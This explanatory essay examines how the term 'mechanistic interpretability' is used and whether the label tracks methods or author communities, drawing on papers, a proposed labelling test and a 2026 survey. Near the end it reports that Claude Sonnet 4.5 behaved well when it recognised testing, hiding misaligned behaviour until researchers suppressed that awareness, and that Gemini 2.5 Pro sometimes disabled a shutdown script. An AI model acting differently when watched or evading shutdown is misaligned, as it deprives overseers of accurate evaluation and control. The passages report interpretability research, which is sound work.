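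This looks like sorting by author, especially as Belinkov co-wrote the ROME paper, but a rule about purpose could produce the same result. The guide defines mechanistic interpretability as reverse engineering a network's weights into algorithms that people can understand. Activation patching helps with that, whereas ROME was meant to edit a model. Nanda's team at Google DeepMind later stated such a rule in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). The rule counts research as mechanistic interpretability if it uses a model's internals to understand or explain behaviour, but not if it uses them for anything else, such as controlling the model.

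The rule doesn't fully justify the guide's classification. It came three years later, so it can't show what Nanda had in mind in 2022. The ROME paper also tried to explain where models store facts, and at least that part should count as mechanistic interpretability under the rule. Still, one classification with a plausible alternative explanation is weak evidence for a claim about how a whole field uses a word.

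Saphra and Wiegreffe also write that the guide avoids a strict technical definition and distinguishes the field by its culture. This is only partly fair, because the guide gives its reverse-engineering definition near the beginning. Culture comes up later, when Nanda compares the field with other research on model internals, which he says arguably includes it. He writes that the field "mostly feels distinct to me", and mentions its culture, its research taste and the kinds of evidence people care about. He also warns that he is biased and that the boundary is fuzzy. The guide is therefore good evidence that a leading member of the community couldn't draw a technical line between mechanistic interpretability and the research closest to it.

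The boundary of the community has moved since 2022. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka cite the ROME paper as an example of activation patching in mechanistic interpretability. David Bau, another of the ROME paper's authors, and Atticus Geiger, whose team used activation patching in 2020, co-wrote *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) with Nanda and others.

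Saphra and Wiegreffe's other main example is the return of gradients, the basis of the saliency maps that Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" to exclude. This shows that no list of permitted techniques defines the field, but it is weak evidence that the field is defined by who writes the papers. Saliency maps apply gradients to the input's pixels, whereas the newer methods apply them to a network's internal parts, often to estimate the results of activation patching without running every experiment. Someone who defined the field by its interest in internals could accept the newer methods and reject saliency maps regardless of who wrote the paper.

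### How to test the claim

Saphra and Wiegreffe explain in a footnote that they assigned a paper to the mechanistic community if its lead authors had entered the field through that community or the related AI alignment community. They assigned it to NLP interpretability if its lead authors had close ties to the ACL's interpretability researchers.

This is a reasonable way to compare the two groups' methods. But it can't also show that the label depends on who the authors are, because the authors' networks already determine which papers count as mechanistic. That would require knowing which papers people actually call mechanistic. The footnote offers some relevant evidence, saying that most of the papers in question either use the label themselves or appeared at mechanistic interpretability venues, but it gives no count.

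The rest of the evidence is mostly historical. The complaints of rediscovery are social-media posts by a few researchers, nearly all speaking for the older field, and they support the claim about shared methods more than the claim about labels. Andreas did address labels in 2024, writing that the difference seemed to be mainly one of "the authors' social network", but he offered this as an impression. Saphra and Wiegreffe had both published in NLP interpretability, although they also discussed their paper with Nanda and Olah. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka also describe two communities, but they cite Saphra and Wiegreffe for it, so they don't confirm it independently.

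A direct test would compare papers that use the same method. Suppose researchers collect 100 papers that use activation patching, 50 from the mechanistic community and 50 from the NLP group, and find the phrase "mechanistic interpretability" in 45 of the first group's papers and 10 of the second's. The method couldn't explain that gap. If the numbers were 45 and 43, use of the label would hardly depend on the group. The researchers would have to classify the methods without seeing the authors' names, and identify the groups by something other than the label, such as where the authors had published before. They would also have to check whether the two groups' papers had different aims, since that could explain a gap instead.

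Nobody appears to have published a labelling or citation study of this kind in 2025 or 2026. The closest is Kowalska and Kwaśnicka's literature search, which mainly shows how difficult one would be. They ran into two problems, which they call exclusion (relevant papers don't use the phrase) and broadness (many matching papers are about something else). In PubMed, a medical database, most results concerned mechanistic explanations in medicine, including work on the brain cancer glioblastoma.

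If the label depended on who wrote a paper, one would expect exclusion, since NLP researchers would be doing the same work under another name. But Kowalska and Kwaśnicka attribute the exclusion to the term's novelty and suggest that many researchers may not know it. They didn't record which community the authors belonged to, so their search can't show which explanation is right.

*Mechanist* (2026) describes a database that may provide better data. The database classifies research on mechanistic interpretability by what was studied, where the results apply and which methods were used. It includes research blogs and draws mainly on OpenAlex, an open index that records authors and citations. But its makers included only papers they judged relevant to mechanistic interpretability, so anyone testing the label would need to add papers that the makers left out.

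### Outsiders who use the label for a method

Some people who use the phrase belong to neither group. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Antibody Language Models Using SAEs* comes from a team led from Oxford's statistics department and interested in designing antibody drugs. The team calls sparse autoencoders "a mechanistic interpretability technique" and says the field explains systems by breaking them down into more elementary computations. With one kind of autoencoder, the team found latents that matched particular antibody regions and genes, but a close match did not guarantee that they could steer what the model generated. With another kind, they found latents that they could use for steering but that were harder to interpret.

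The team uses the phrase for an approach, and it would mean the same if somebody else had written the paper. Saphra and Wiegreffe's sorting rule has no obvious place for such a team. The example doesn't completely refute the cultural account, because the team took its steering method from Anthropic and may have picked up the name with it. In that case the label would depend on where a technique came from, and outsiders could acquire it by adopting the technique. That is a much weaker claim than that the label names a group of authors.

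Some reviewers also choose papers by method. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) includes work on circuits, sparse autoencoders, transcoders and steering vectors, and excludes explanations that treat the model as a black box. It covers work from 2018 onwards, so it can include papers older than the term.

The label is least settled for probes. In *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, Davies and Khakzar (2024) observe that the usual definition in terms of reverse engineering clearly covers the search for circuits, but find it less clear whether it covers probes for concepts that researchers chose in advance. They propose instead to classify research by what it studies, using "semantic interpretation" for what a model represents and "algorithmic interpretation" for the operations it performs.

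By 2026, some authors were counting probes as mechanistic. *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* audits ten "mechanistic interpretability papers", two of which are probing studies. Who wrote a paper probably had the most influence on whether it was called mechanistic in borderline cases like these, where the definition could be read either way. Few people would have refused to call a causally tested circuit mechanistic just because its authors came from NLP.

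### A new definition and a change of direction

In November 2025, Kowalska and Kwaśnicka responded to the confusion by redefining mechanistic interpretability as studying a network's inner computations and translating them into algorithms that people can understand. They wanted to bring the field together with other research on model internals while keeping its focus on computation. Their definition is closer to the broad cultural sense than the narrow one, because it doesn't depend on which community did the work. But it is still much narrower than interpretability research as a whole, because it excludes methods that treat the model as a black box.

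At about the same time, Nanda's team at Google DeepMind announced that it had given up trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. Nanda presented the change in a talk dated 1 December, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025). The team now judges methods by their success on measurable tasks and tries the simplest methods first. One reason for the change was disappointment with sparse autoencoders. The team had spent much of 2024 on them and had expected classifiers built from their latents to cope better with unfamiliar data, but this mostly turned out to be wrong.

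The team's main example of the new approach is a project at Anthropic. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, its existing tests found misaligned behaviour 0 per cent of the time, because the model often recognised that it was being tested and behaved well. Researchers then subtracted a steering vector for this awareness, made from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and the rate rose to about 8 per cent. Google DeepMind describes the project as "not being mech interp", because its main result was an application rather than an explanation, but says mechanistic interpretability researchers were best placed to do it.

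Another of the team's examples doesn't use a model's internals. While solving mathematics problems, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was supposed to shut it down. The researchers read its written reasoning and concluded that conflicting instructions had confused it. When they changed the prompt to say that shutdown took absolute priority, the model always complied.

In the narrow cultural sense, all of this would be mechanistic interpretability because members of the community did it, but the team says its new approach is not. It summarises its wider scope as "mechanistic OR interpretability", meaning any work that either uses a model's internals or tries to understand the model. It also says it doesn't particularly care what people call the team.

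The announcement therefore supports the narrow cultural sense in part, because it is strong evidence of a community whose members share skills and tastes that they can take to other kinds of work. The team calls these people "mech interp researchers". But it still uses "mechanistic interpretability" for a kind of research, and applies its definition strictly enough to exclude much of its own current work, which counts against the narrow sense. The announcement doesn't support the broad cultural sense either, because it classes interpretability research that ignores a model's internals as "black box interpretability".

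### Six orientations

The survey that Barez and colleagues, including Saphra, published in November 2026 describes a more united field than Saphra and Wiegreffe did in 2024. It says that research communities in NLP, computer vision and elsewhere once worked separately on related questions and "increasingly converged under this term". It also includes much earlier research in the field's history, such as Geoffrey Hinton's 1986 work on how networks represent concepts. The narrow cultural sense would exclude that work, because the community didn't exist in 1986. The account of convergence comes from participants rather than a count of papers, but they include researchers from both traditions.

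The survey's own definition is close to the narrow technical sense, because it requires an analysis to examine the model's internals and use interventions to support causal claims.

Later, the survey divides current research into six orientations, which differ in their goals and assumptions:

| Orientation | Aim | Must it use internals? |
|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic | Make progress on measurable tasks that stand in for safety problems | No |
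| Ambitious | Explain completely how a model computes its answers | Yes |
| Developmental | Explain how abilities and internal structures form during training | Yes |
| Across time | Predict and shape what a model will learn | Not always |
| Introspective | Have models explain themselves | No |
| Automated | Use AI systems to find and describe features and circuits at scale | Yes |

These can overlap. For instance, a researcher might use automated tools for an ambitious project, or use a simple probe during training as an early warning of bad behaviour.

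The survey's introduction presents most of these orientations as different approaches "within safety-driven mechanistic interpretability research", but the chapter describing them calls them orientations of "AI interpretability". This inconsistency would be expected if the two phrases had become nearly interchangeable, so the survey's range gives some support to the broad cultural sense, although its definition does not. Google DeepMind had said that its pragmatic approach was not mechanistic interpretability, but a year later the survey's introduction included it. Introspective research is even further from the definition, because a user can do it by asking a chatbot to explain its last answer, without accessing or intervening on the model's internals.
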